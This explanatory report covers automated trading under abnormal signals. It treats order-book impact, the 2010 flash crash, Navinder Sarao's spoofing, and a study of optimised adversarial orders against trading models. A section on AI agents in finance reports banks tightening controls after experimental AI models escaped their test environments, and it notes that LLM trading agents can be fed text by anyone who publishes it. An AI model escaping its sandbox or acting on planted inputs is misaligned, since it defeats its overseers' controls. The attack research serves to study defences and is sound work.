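# Automated trading under manipulated and abnormal market signals, and how flash crashes are told from genuine corrections

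## How automated trading works, and what makes a price fall temporary or lasting

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other assets without a person approving each order. Some only split a big order into small ones. In others, a large language model (LLM), software trained on huge amounts of text, processes the news and picks a trade. All of them act on signals, such as prices, other traders' orders, trading volume or headlines. A program that acts on a bad signal can lose a lot of money in seconds, and its trades can move the price far enough to trigger other programs.

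A 5% fall in a minute looks much the same whether the company is suddenly worth less or a large seller happened to arrive when few people were buying. A trader who mistakes one for the other can lose money by selling just before the price recovers or by buying when it won't.

### The order book

Most exchanges run on an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the best bid, and the lowest price anyone will accept is the best ask. People often quote the midpoint of the two as "the price". A trader in a hurry can send a market order, which trades at the best prices available, whatever they are.

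Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker bidding $99.90 and asking $100.10 makes 20 cents on each share it buys and resells if the price holds steady. If the price starts to move quickly, 20 cents is too little to justify the risk, and the market maker can cancel its orders in a fraction of a second. Liquidity, meaning how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far, therefore tends to shrink when people most want it.

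Suppose the best bid for a share is 99.90 dollars and the best ask is 100.10, so the midpoint is 100.00, and the buying side of the book is thin. A market order to sell 2,000 shares is filled at the best bid first, then at successively lower bids.

| Bid price | Shares bid for | Shares sold | Cash received | Average price so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.90 | 200 | 200 | 19,980 | 99.90 |
| 99.50 | 300 | 300 | 29,850 | 99.66 |
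| 98.80 | 500 | 500 | 49,400 | 99.23 |
| 97.50 | 400 | 400 | 39,000 | 98.74 |
| 95.00 | 800 | 600 | 57,000 | 97.62 |

The seller gets 195,230 dollars, or about 97.62 a share, which is 2.38 below the midpoint. Half the order would have sold for an average of 99.23, or 0.77 below the midpoint, so doubling the size roughly tripled the cost per share. With ten times as many shares at each level, the whole order would have sold at 99.90, so nearly all of the loss came from selling quickly into a thin order book.

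The last trade was at 95.00, the best bid is now 95.00 with 200 shares behind it, and the best ask is still 100.10. A program that follows the last trade measures a 5% fall. A program that follows the midpoint between bid and ask calculates a price of 97.55, which is about half that fall. A program that checks the gap between bid and ask measures a widening from 0.20 to 5.10.

### The same trades with two endings

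Suppose the seller is a pension fund raising cash to pay its members, and nothing has happened to the company. Other traders see shares trading at 95.00, find no news, and bid, because buying there and reselling near 100 makes about 5%. Market makers also return, and twenty minutes later the midpoint is 99.80.

In another version of this sale, the seller knows that the company has lost its largest customer, and the announcement comes out ten minutes after the sale. New bids appear at 95.10, sellers cut their asks to 95.30, and the midpoint settles at 95.20.

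Price impact is the price change caused by a trade, and it has a temporary part and a permanent part. If the price starts at S, falls to a low of L and is E at some later time, the permanent part is S − E, the temporary part is E − L, and the fraction of the fall that has reversed is (E − L) / (S − L). For the pension fund's sale, the permanent part is 0.20 and the temporary part is 4.80, so 96% of the fall reversed. For the sale ahead of bad news, which produced exactly the same trades, the permanent part is 4.80 and the temporary part is 0.20, so only 4% reversed.

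The pension fund's sale caused a miniature flash crash, a steep price fall that happens within minutes or hours and mostly reverses soon after because the asset's value has not changed. (The best-known flash crash hit US markets on 6 May 2010.) The other sale began a genuine correction, a price fall that lasts because traders have revised their estimates of what the asset is worth.

A regime change is a lasting shift in how a market behaves, such as in its volatility or the way assets move together. It need not leave the price lower. If the share returned to 99.80 but market makers spent the next six months quoting half as many shares at twice the gap between their buying and selling prices, the fall would count as a flash crash and the thinner market after it as a regime change. If a program had learned before the crash how far a 2,000-share sale moves the price, its estimate would now be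 wrong every day, even though the price had recovered.

### Why the label comes late

Nobody can look up what a share is worth. Traders infer it, partly from each other's orders, and a large sale is ambiguous evidence. Imagine a market maker who thinks there is a 2% chance that hidden bad news has cut the value from 100 to 95. An estimate of the value is then 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 95, or 99.90. Suppose that a sale this large turns up on half of the days when such news is leaking, but on only 1% of ordinary days. After seeing the sale, the market maker's probability of bad news becomes

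(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51.

The estimate drops to about 97.47. This is reasonable, but it will be wrong by about 2.50 either way, because the true value is either 100 or 95. Even a careful trader therefore marks the price down after an innocent sale, and the price can't recover until people are confident that the seller knew nothing special.

Some early evidence can help show whether a fall will last. If the company's bonds, its options and its competitors' shares haven't moved, bad news is less likely. If new bids quickly replace those that were filled, other traders evidently doubt there is bad news too. Statistical tests can also flag an abnormal fall while it is still happening. But this evidence is not conclusive, and gathering it takes time. A holder whose program waits ten minutes instead of selling at 95.00 ends up 4.80 a share better off if the price returns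 to 99.80, but 5.00 a share worse off if it falls to 90.00.

Whether a fall looks temporary also depends on when the price is measured, so a claim that it was temporary means little without a stated horizon. Suppose that, before the lost customer became public, bargain hunters had pushed the price back up to 98.00. Anyone measuring at that moment would have found 60% of the fall reversed and might well have called it a flash crash. By the close, the figure was 4%. The opposite mistake is also possible. The pension fund's share could recover by lunchtime and then sink to 94 two months later on poor sales. Measured over a quarter, the morning's drop would look lasting, even though the later fall had a separate cause.

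### What different programs take as input

A fixed-rule execution algorithm carries out a decision that somebody has already made. For example, a fund manager decides to sell 500,000 shares, and the algorithm splits the order into pieces to limit its effect on the price. One common rule spreads the sales evenly over the day. Another sells a fixed proportion, say 10%, of whatever volume the market is trading. These rules use the number of shares left to sell, the time, recent volume and current quotes, but no estimate of what the company is worth. An engineer can work out beforehand what such a rule will do in abnormal conditions, but this is an advantage only if someone does it. A rule tied to volume, for instance, sells faster when volume jumps, even if the jump comes from panic selling.

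A trained prediction model also takes numbers as input, but its behaviour comes from past data instead of a rule that someone wrote. Typical inputs are the prices and sizes at the top five or ten levels of the order book, along with recent trades and cancellations. The output might be the probability that the midpoint will rise over the next few seconds. One simple input is the imbalance of the book, (B − A) / (B + A), where B is the number of shares bid for and A is the number on offer. It ranges from −1, when there are only sell orders, to +1, when there are only buy orders. Because nobody wrote the model's rule, it is harder to predict how it will respond to a book unlike any in its training data.

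An LLM trading agent uses a large language model to read market information and choose or place trades. Its input is mostly text, such as headlines, company filings and social media posts, usually with some price data and a log of the agent's earlier decisions. An LLM responds far more slowly than the fastest trading programs, so any advantage it has lies in interpretation. Because it reads many kinds of text, anyone who can publish text can potentially supply it with an input.

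Firms can use these systems in sequence. An LLM agent might choose which share to trade, a prediction model when to trade it, and an execution algorithm how large each order should be. If a false headline leads the agent to sell, the execution algorithm still produces a well-paced series of sales, and a check that examines only the orders would find nothing wrong with them.

### How signals go bad

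An adversarial input is data that someone creates or alters to make an automated system decide wrongly. One example is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply or demand. The bids in the thin book above totalled 2,200 shares. Suppose the asks did too, so the imbalance was zero. A trader then adds a 4,400-share sell order slightly above the best ask, where it probably won't trade, and intends to cancel it. The imbalance falls to −0.5. A model trained to predict a price fall from such a reading sells, and the trader buys from it at a lower price.

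Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives, can occur without anyone manipulating the market. For example, a model trained on two quiet years in which nearly every 1% dip reversed within the hour would learn to buy dips. In a genuine correction, it would buy at 99, 98 and 97, because dips reversed in its training data.

Positive feedback is a loop in which a price fall triggers selling that pushes the price lower. If another investor has left a standing instruction to sell 500 shares when the price touches 97, the trade at 95.00 sets it off. Only 200 shares of demand remain at 95.00, so the rest of the sale must go to lower bids, where it may set off someone else's instruction. If every 1% fall causes selling that takes off a further *g*%, the total percentage fall from an initial 1% is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *g*)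 when *g* is below one. The total is 2% when *g* is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.9. When *g* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive or trading stops. *g* can rise during a fall, because falling prices thin the order book and a thinner book raises *g*.

The checks that help a trading program with a bad signal depend on where the signal came from. Deliberate manipulation includes fake news and fake orders, known as spoofing. Checking a second, independent source catches many false headlines but does little against spoofing, because the fake order really is in the book and every data feed shows it. Ignoring orders that have been in the book for less than a second would help, but the program would also miss honest orders that have just arrived.

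Some abnormal signals are unintentional errors, as when a trader types three zeros too many or a data feed keeps repeating an old price. Simple checks, such as comparing feeds and rejecting prices outside a set band, catch many of these errors. But a price band can also reject a correct price on the rare day when the market moves that far.

The trade at 95.00 was genuine, since a buyer and a seller agreed on it and the exchange reported it correctly. But the market was almost empty, and the price was misleading only to a program that took it for the value of the company. Comparing feeds is useless here because they all agree. A program can instead check how many shares traded at that price and how many bids are left, or use an average over a longer period. Such an average is useful to a lender that automatically sells borrowers' collateral when its price drops, but it makes the lender slow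 to notice a real collapse. In practice the sources of misleading prices overlap, as when a mistyped order empties the order book and the trades that follow are real but their prices are poor measures of the company's value.

### How far finance had deployed AI agents by late 2026

Execution algorithms and prediction models have traded for years without a human approving each trade. AI agents, mostly built on LLMs, are newer. The best evidence on their spread in Britain comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth AI survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's news report on the survey, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents.

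Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and finish an action with little real-time human involvement. A firm can appear in more than one category.

These figures cover all of finance, insurers and banks included, and not trading alone. The commonest agents were for office productivity and coding. A closer figure for present purposes concerns sensitive jobs, among them placing trades, starting payments and signing off decisions about customers. At most 9% of firms had agents doing any one of these or planned to within a year. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported the same pattern for the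 trade press. (The 86% is the share of firms using AI of any sort.)

Two per cent of 105 is only about two firms, and a count of firms doesn't show how much money their agents handle. The firms also reported on themselves. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that LLM agents were moving British markets in 2026. The low autonomy of new agents doesn't show that people were making most of the trades, because older programs that act alone could have made them.

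Although 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, which is how a firm would notice a distribution shift. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on a *Financial Times* report, raised the possibility that an ordinary error in one supplier's update could make several firms miscalculate their risk at once.

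The same article named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November 2026 that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders are not neutral judges of whether software can replace them, but their view fits the survey. It conflicts somewhat with *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026), which described agents taking on trading, treasury and wealth management roles at major US banks in July. Both are probably right, since an agent can do a lot of work on a trading desk without having the authority to choose trades.

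Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some US banks were limiting how long internal AI agents can keep working, separating them from critical systems and preparing to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. The banks were responding to a series of incidents in which experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environments. The measures apply to banking in general.

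The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, also judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was still limited. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee worried that many agents responding to similar information could speed up market moves, even if every agent worked as intended. The Bank is studying this with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets.

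## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of that within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The flash crash in those figures happened within a genuine correction. Bad news from Europe had been pushing shares down since the morning, and about a third of the Dow's fall remained at the close. Only the plunge after 2:40 pm reversed almost completely.

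The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released on 30 September 2010. It is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 pm

The staffs traced the crash to a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value is $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day. The seller of a contract gains $50 for every point the index falls, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a drop.

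At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using an execution algorithm. The regulators did not name the company, but Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identified it as Waddell & Reed. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a day since the start of the year. The market was already thin, as the value of waiting buy orders had fallen by more than half since the early morning.

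The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. They also included arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the S&P 500 shares themselves or SPY, a fund that holds those shares. This moved the selling pressure from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock markets.

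By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. Over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000 of these, and the E-mini fell by about 3%. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the staffs called "hot-potato" trading.

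At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It is designed to keep stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, from triggering one another. It halts trading if these orders would otherwise move the price more than a set distance, which was six index points for the E-mini. During a halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new opening price.

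Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and then climbed. The fund's algorithm kept selling as the market rose and finished its order at about 2:51.

Many individual shares were hit hardest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Falling prices had triggered stop orders from ordinary investors, and few buyers were left. Nautilus reports that shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from roughly $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Some Apple shares traded at nearly $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which market makers used to post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote, never expecting anyone to trade on them. They were briefly the best quotes left, so market orders traded against them.

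Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled them that evening. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the plunge.

### Volume and liquidity

A rule that sells 9% of volume is sensible if volume roughly shows how much the market can absorb, as it usually does. But if a high-frequency trader buys a contract from the fund and resells it to another, who resells it again, volume rises by three contracts even though nobody has yet bought the contract to hold it.

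Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. In one case, each contract it sells goes to a buyer who keeps it. In the other, each contract it sells trades ten times within the minute, including the fund's sale.

| Minute | Contracts sold if nobody resells | Contracts sold if each trades ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
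| 2 | 981 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 988 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 989 | 3,095 |
| 5 | 989 | 3,686 |

Without reselling, the algorithm's selling pace settles at 989 contracts a minute, but reselling makes it keep climbing towards 9,000 even though no additional investor wants to own the contracts. If each contract trades *m* times, total volume approaches 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*). If *m* exceeds about 11, volume grows without limit. This positive feedback operates through volume, so the algorithm would speed up even if the price did not change.

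The rule's pace depended heavily on the day's trading volume. On the three previous days, the E-mini averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume, a 9% rule would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the algorithm sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, five times as fast. An earlier sale of this size by the same fund, which used some manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time, took more than five hours.

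Heavy trading by frightened investors and arbitrageurs contributed to the high volume along with reselling, and high-frequency traders' share of the whole day's volume was lower than usual. The table shows how reselling adds to volume, but it doesn't estimate how much it added that day.

A cap on contracts per minute would have prevented the acceleration. If the fund had capped its sales at the pace of an ordinary day, it would have sold about 55,000 contracts by 4:15 pm, when the E-mini closed for its daily maintenance break. The fund would then have lacked about $1.1 billion of its intended protection on an evening when nobody knew what Europe would do next. A price limit has the same drawback to a greater degree, because it stops the sale when the market falls, which is when the fund most needs the hedge.

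A rule could also use the waiting buy orders instead of past trades. Nine per cent of the bids at 2:45:28 would have been fewer than 95 contracts, when the algorithm was selling about 2,700 a minute. But such a rule depends on the bids being genuine, and it would sell very slowly in a market where buyers tend to hide their orders.

### Why market makers withdrew

The regulators' staffs interviewed trading firms and found that many had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far too fast, and a person then had to look at what was happening. The systems paused because a sudden apparent fall of 5% in a large company's shares is more often caused by a broken data feed than by a real event, and a market maker that keeps quoting from a broken feed can lose a lot of money in seconds.

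The people who reviewed the situation found further reasons not to trade. Their firms might already be near their loss or position limits, and their systems might not cope with the volume. The exchanges might also cancel trades afterwards, which is a serious risk for anyone who trades in pairs. A firm that buys a share at $20 and immediately sells an equivalent at $38 has locked in a profit, but if the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold something it doesn't own in a rising market.

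A market maker also has to worry that the seller knows something it doesn't. Bellia and colleagues (2025), who studied electronic market makers during extreme price falls, describe how this fear can outweigh the expected earnings from quoting. The market maker may then stop supplying liquidity or even start selling too.

Each of these decisions protected the firm that made it but left a thinner order book for the others. Suppose five firms supply equal shares of the bids and pause after falls of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. With all five present, a sale of a given size lowers the price by 1%, and the first firm pauses. With four firms left, a second sale of the same size lowers the price by another 1.25%. The total fall is now 2.25%, so two more firms pause. A third such sale lowers the price by another 2.5%, bringing the total fall to 4.75%, and the last two firms pause, leaving no bids. If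 all five firms had stayed, the three sales would have lowered the price by 3%.

Dealers normally fill most ordinary investors' orders from their own holdings, without sending them to an exchange. On 6 May many dealers also withdrew and passed these orders on to the exchanges, which added to the selling there just as bids were disappearing.

Loosening the pauses would be a doubtful remedy, because a firm that kept quoting through every 5% fall would have done well on 6 May but very badly on a day when its data feed had failed. Checking a second feed would have ruled out bad data, since the low prices came from real trades, but firms would still have feared cancelled trades and better-informed sellers.

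### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied the E-mini most closely, in *The Flash Crash* (2017). Their data covered every regular daytime E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 in all. They first picked out the intermediaries, accounts that traded a lot and kept their holdings small compared with their volume. They called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, Market Makers. To keep behaviour on 6 May from affecting the grouping, they used only the three days before the crash to sort the accounts.

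Neither group could hold many contracts. The High Frequency Traders' combined position never went much beyond 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never passed 1,500. While prices were falling on 6 May, longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. A looser group that included arbitrageurs bought most of the excess. The arbitrageurs could take more because they were selling shares to offset the contracts they bought.

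Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. Outside the crash, when the price fell by one tick (0.25 index points), the High Frequency Traders sold about 31 contracts on balance in the same second and the slower Market Makers bought about 15. During the crash, the High Frequency Traders sold about 33, but the Market Makers bought only about 1. The Market Makers tended to sell a second after each fall and then buy again over the following seconds, which the researchers interpret as a delayed version of their usual pattern.

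The unchanged pattern was still harmful. On the ordinary days, High Frequency Traders did about 34% of the selling into the best bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold there before the bid dropped. They were good at taking the last orders at a price just before it moved. This costs slower traders a fraction of a cent per share in a deep market, but when bids are scarce, it uses up the ones that remain.

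In a 2011 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The published version is more cautious and emphasises that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both can be true, because the same trading pattern can be tolerable on a normal day and do damage on an abnormal one.

The estimate behind the finding of no change is imprecise because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes, and a shift of a third in either direction could easily have gone undetected. More importantly, the data contain only completed trades. A firm that cancelled all its bids but kept trading against other people's would look much the same, so the data can't show how far the high-frequency traders withdrew their quotes.

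### The argument over the cause

The day after the joint findings appeared, CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the attention given to one seller. CME argued that the fund was hedging a $75 billion portfolio for legitimate reasons, and that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling.

An algorithm set to sell 9% of volume will account for about 9% of volume however much damage it does, so the second percentage does not show that the order was harmless. The 1.3% figure has a similar weakness, since daily volume counts a contract again every time someone resells it. A better measure is that the order was more than twelve times what intermediaries were willing to hold.

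CME's argument about the state of the market was stronger. The fund sold more than half of its contracts after the five-second pause, more than twice as fast as before it, but the price rose. So the order's size can't explain the fall by itself. The shortage of buyers also mattered. The fund wasn't to blame for that shortage, though it could have chosen an algorithm that adjusted to it.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), suggest why buyers were so scarce. Normally, if the E-mini becomes slightly cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, so someone selling E-minis can in effect reach buyers of US shares in every market. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the E-mini buyers, and the same order moves the price much further.

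Their evidence is that prices in different markets stopped lining up just before the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose links broke first were also the first to crash. Their explanation predicts this order, but it would also appear if something else, such as market makers pausing, broke the links and emptied the order books at nearly the same time. In the paper, they call their evidence suggestive.

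This can be reconciled with the regulators' account, in which arbitrage spread the crash from futures to shares, if arbitrageurs carried the selling into the share markets for about the first ten minutes and then stopped. They had good reason to stop, because an exchange might cancel only one of a pair of trades.

Analysts disagree about how the fund's orders reached the market. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the algorithm only offered contracts and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the sell programme's own trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once. Their evidence is stronger, but the dispute matters less than it seems to, because a large queue of offers that grows every minute can also push a price down.

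The argument reopened in 2015, when US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing the E-mini that day. CME Group (2015) responded that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint findings that the triggering sale took place in that market.

### What a system could have known at 2:45 pm

The clearest sign that the fall was temporary was the emptiness of the order book, which a program that watched only the gap between bid and ask could have missed. Terrence Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that the E-mini's gap was a single tick for most of the hour from 2 to 3 pm. Meanwhile, the number of contracts waiting behind the best prices was falling towards 1% of its morning level. Anyone with a data feed could see this because the exchange published the orders priced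 within ten ticks of the last trade.

Market makers also leave when they fear real bad news, so an empty order book doesn't prove that a fall is a flash crash. Comparing the prices of related assets helps to separate the two cases. If investors had decided that 500 companies were worth 5% less, the E-mini, SPY and the companies' shares should all have fallen by about the same amount. Instead their prices were drifting apart, which pointed to a problem in the trading rather than in the companies. A system needed accurate timing to make this comparison, because a feed that runs a second late produces false gaps when prices move this fast.

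The news was less useful. Nothing announced at 2:40 explained a plunge at 2:45, but there were many worrying reports from Europe that day, and a program could have missed an important one. Trading volume was misleading, because heavy trading looked like strong interest from both sides. According to its inventors, VPIN, an indicator designed to detect dangerous order flow, was abnormal for hours before the crash.

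Only the exchange had the most valuable information, because its records identified the account behind each trade, while everyone else saw anonymous trades. It could in principle have seen that one customer had sold about 35,000 contracts while the high-frequency traders ended up holding almost none. But it did not necessarily know how much the customer had left to sell, or why the customer was selling.

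The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to enter orders without the price moving away from them, and they did. Their return was better evidence about whether the fall was a genuine correction than had been available before the pause. Craig Donohue (2010), then chief executive of CME Group, credited the pause with letting the market find liquidity at a crucial time. One success doesn't show that a pause always works, and the price might have recovered anyway once it was low enough. But any trading system can test whether bids return, and in this case the test took only seconds.

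Waiting to find out whether the fall was genuine was a fair gamble even before the pause. The E-mini fell to a low of 1,056 and was back at about 1,113 by 3:00 pm, so a trader who held on instead of selling at the bottom was $2,850 a contract better off by then. Had the fall been genuine and continued for another 5%, waiting would have cost about $2,640 a contract. On those numbers, waiting made sense for anyone who put the chance of a rebound above roughly 48% and could absorb the loss if they were wrong.

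The evidence at 2:45 p.m. concerned the last few minutes, and it supported a recovery to about where the E-mini had been when the plunge began, but not a return to the morning's prices. A program that bought and held until the whole day's loss was recovered would still have been holding at the close.

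## Deceptive orders and the models that read the order book

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures in London. In April 2015 US authorities made public a case against him for manipulation and spoofing. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao's main tool was a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few ticks above the best ask and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders could see these orders, but the price was unlikely to reach them. On twelve days the CFTC chose as examples, the orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. Sarao cancelled more than 99% of them without a trade.

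The exchange showed only the total number of contracts waiting at each price, so programs that tracked the imbalance of the order book counted Sarao's orders as real supply. His orders often made up about 20% of the sell side and sometimes 40%. If honest traders were bidding for 10,000 contracts and offering another 10,000, a 20% share would move the imbalance from 0 to −0.11, and a 40% share would move it to −0.25. When programs sold in response, Sarao could buy back contracts for less than he had sold them for. The price typically rebounded once he cancelled the false orders, and he traded on the rebound too.

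The programs had good reason to use the order book, because its imbalance is a useful signal on ordinary days. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured how well it predicted trading on Nasdaq in April 2023. They called the book sell-heavy when more than two-thirds of the shares at the best bid and ask were for sale, and buy-heavy when more than two-thirds were bids. Market orders to sell Apple shares arrived about ten times as often in a sell-heavy book as in a buy-heavy one. These orders were smaller, but they still added up to about five times as many shares per second. For Microsoft and Tesla, sell orders also arrived more often in a sell-heavy book, but they were so small that fewer shares changed hands.

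### What Sarao admitted, and the dispute over the crash

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts against him, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching on the layering program 3,653 times and making at least $12.9 million from four spoofing methods, about three-quarters of it from this program. The spoofing count concerned a single day in March 2014, as the specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011.

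He settled the civil case at the same time and admitted the allegations in the complaint (CFTC, 2016). The settlement required him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and repay the $12.9 million, and it permanently banned him from trading, according to a second CFTC release (2016).

The timing complicates the claim that Sarao caused the crash. On 6 May his layering program ran from 12:17 to 2:40 pm New York time, offering 3,000 and later 3,600 contracts, and the E-mini fell 3.6% over those hours. The steepest part of the fall began a minute after he switched the program off, whereas on other days the price typically recovered when he did so. His spoofing hadn't stopped altogether, though, because he kept placing large, short-lived sell orders by hand until about 2:45.

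The CFTC alleged only that Sarao's orders added to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the conditions for the crash. This is plausible, because buyers who see heavy selling pressure for two hours may lower or withdraw their bids, leaving fewer bids to absorb the mutual fund's $4.1 billion sale.

But the book would have been lopsided without his orders. At 2:40 his 3,600 contracts almost equalled the buy side. Over the preceding hours his orders had made up 20% to 29% of the sell side. If that range still held at 2:40, the imbalance was between −0.55 and −0.67 with his orders and between −0.42 and −0.60 without them. This doesn't settle the matter either, because other traders may have placed some of their sell orders in response to his.

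The program ran on at least 442 trading days, only one of which was the day of the crash, 6 May 2010, so layering was clearly not enough to cause a crash by itself, though it could still have made a fragile market worse. In his criminal plea he admitted spoofing heavily that day, but not causing the crash. He admitted the CFTC's allegations as part of a settlement, and that admission doesn't measure how much his orders contributed. CME denied that the futures market was to blame at all. The evidence fits a small contribution through thinner bids better than a leading role, but nobody in the case estimated its size.

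### Letting an optimiser choose the false orders

Sarao designed his deceptive orders by hand. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether mathematical optimisation could find such orders automatically.

The researchers trained models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model received one minute of data, in 6,000 snapshots, and predicted whether the price ten seconds later would be up, down or about the same. The researchers reduced every snapshot to one number, the size-weighted average price. This is the average of the ten best bids and ten best asks, with each price weighted by the number of shares waiting there.

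The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That is a small advantage, but profitable price predictors typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

The attacker could add whole shares at the twenty displayed prices and nothing else. In symbols, the attacker's problem was to

maximise over *a*: *L*( *f*( SWA( *x* + *p*(*a*) ) ), *y* ), subject to *C*(*a*) ≤ *c*.

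*x* is the recorded minute of order-book snapshots, and *a* is the list of orders that the attacker adds. An order stays in the book until someone trades at its price, so *p*(*a*) is the number of shares that the attacker's orders add to each snapshot. SWA computes the size-weighted average of the altered book, and *f* is the model that makes a prediction from that average. The correct answer is *y*, and the loss *L* is larger when the model gives *y* a lower probability. *C*(*a*) is the total dollar value of the attacker's orders, and *c* is the limit on it, which the researchers set at $100,000. The attacker looks for orders that make *L* as large as possible while keeping *C*(*a*) within that limit.

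The table shows each model's percentage accuracy before and after the attack. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a type of neural network designed for sequential data.

| Stock | Linear model | Ordinary neural network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 34.7 → 16.7 | 36.6 → 7.2 | 36.4 → 21.8 |
| General Electric | 36.4 → 19.5 | 36.9 → 9.9 | 35.7 → 20.6 |
| Nvidia | 34.2 → 29.0 | 35.7 → 27.6 | 37.1 → 35.6 |

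The attack overturned about four in five of the ordinary network's correct predictions for Ford. Successful attacks on it needed about $24,000 of orders on average and added only 0.4% to the shares in the book. These orders were carefully chosen; random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points for any model. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so adding even one share changed the average in coarse steps.

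These losses overstate the danger, because the attacker knew more than a real one would. It had the correct answer *y*, which depends on what the price does next, and it knew the inner workings of the model. It also saw the whole minute before choosing its first order, whereas a real attacker has to place orders before the rest of the minute has happened.

The researchers therefore looked for one sequence of orders that would work on many different minutes. The problem becomes to

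minimise over *a*: Σᵢ *L*( *f*( SWA( *x*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ(*a*) ) ), *t* ) + *γT*(*a*).

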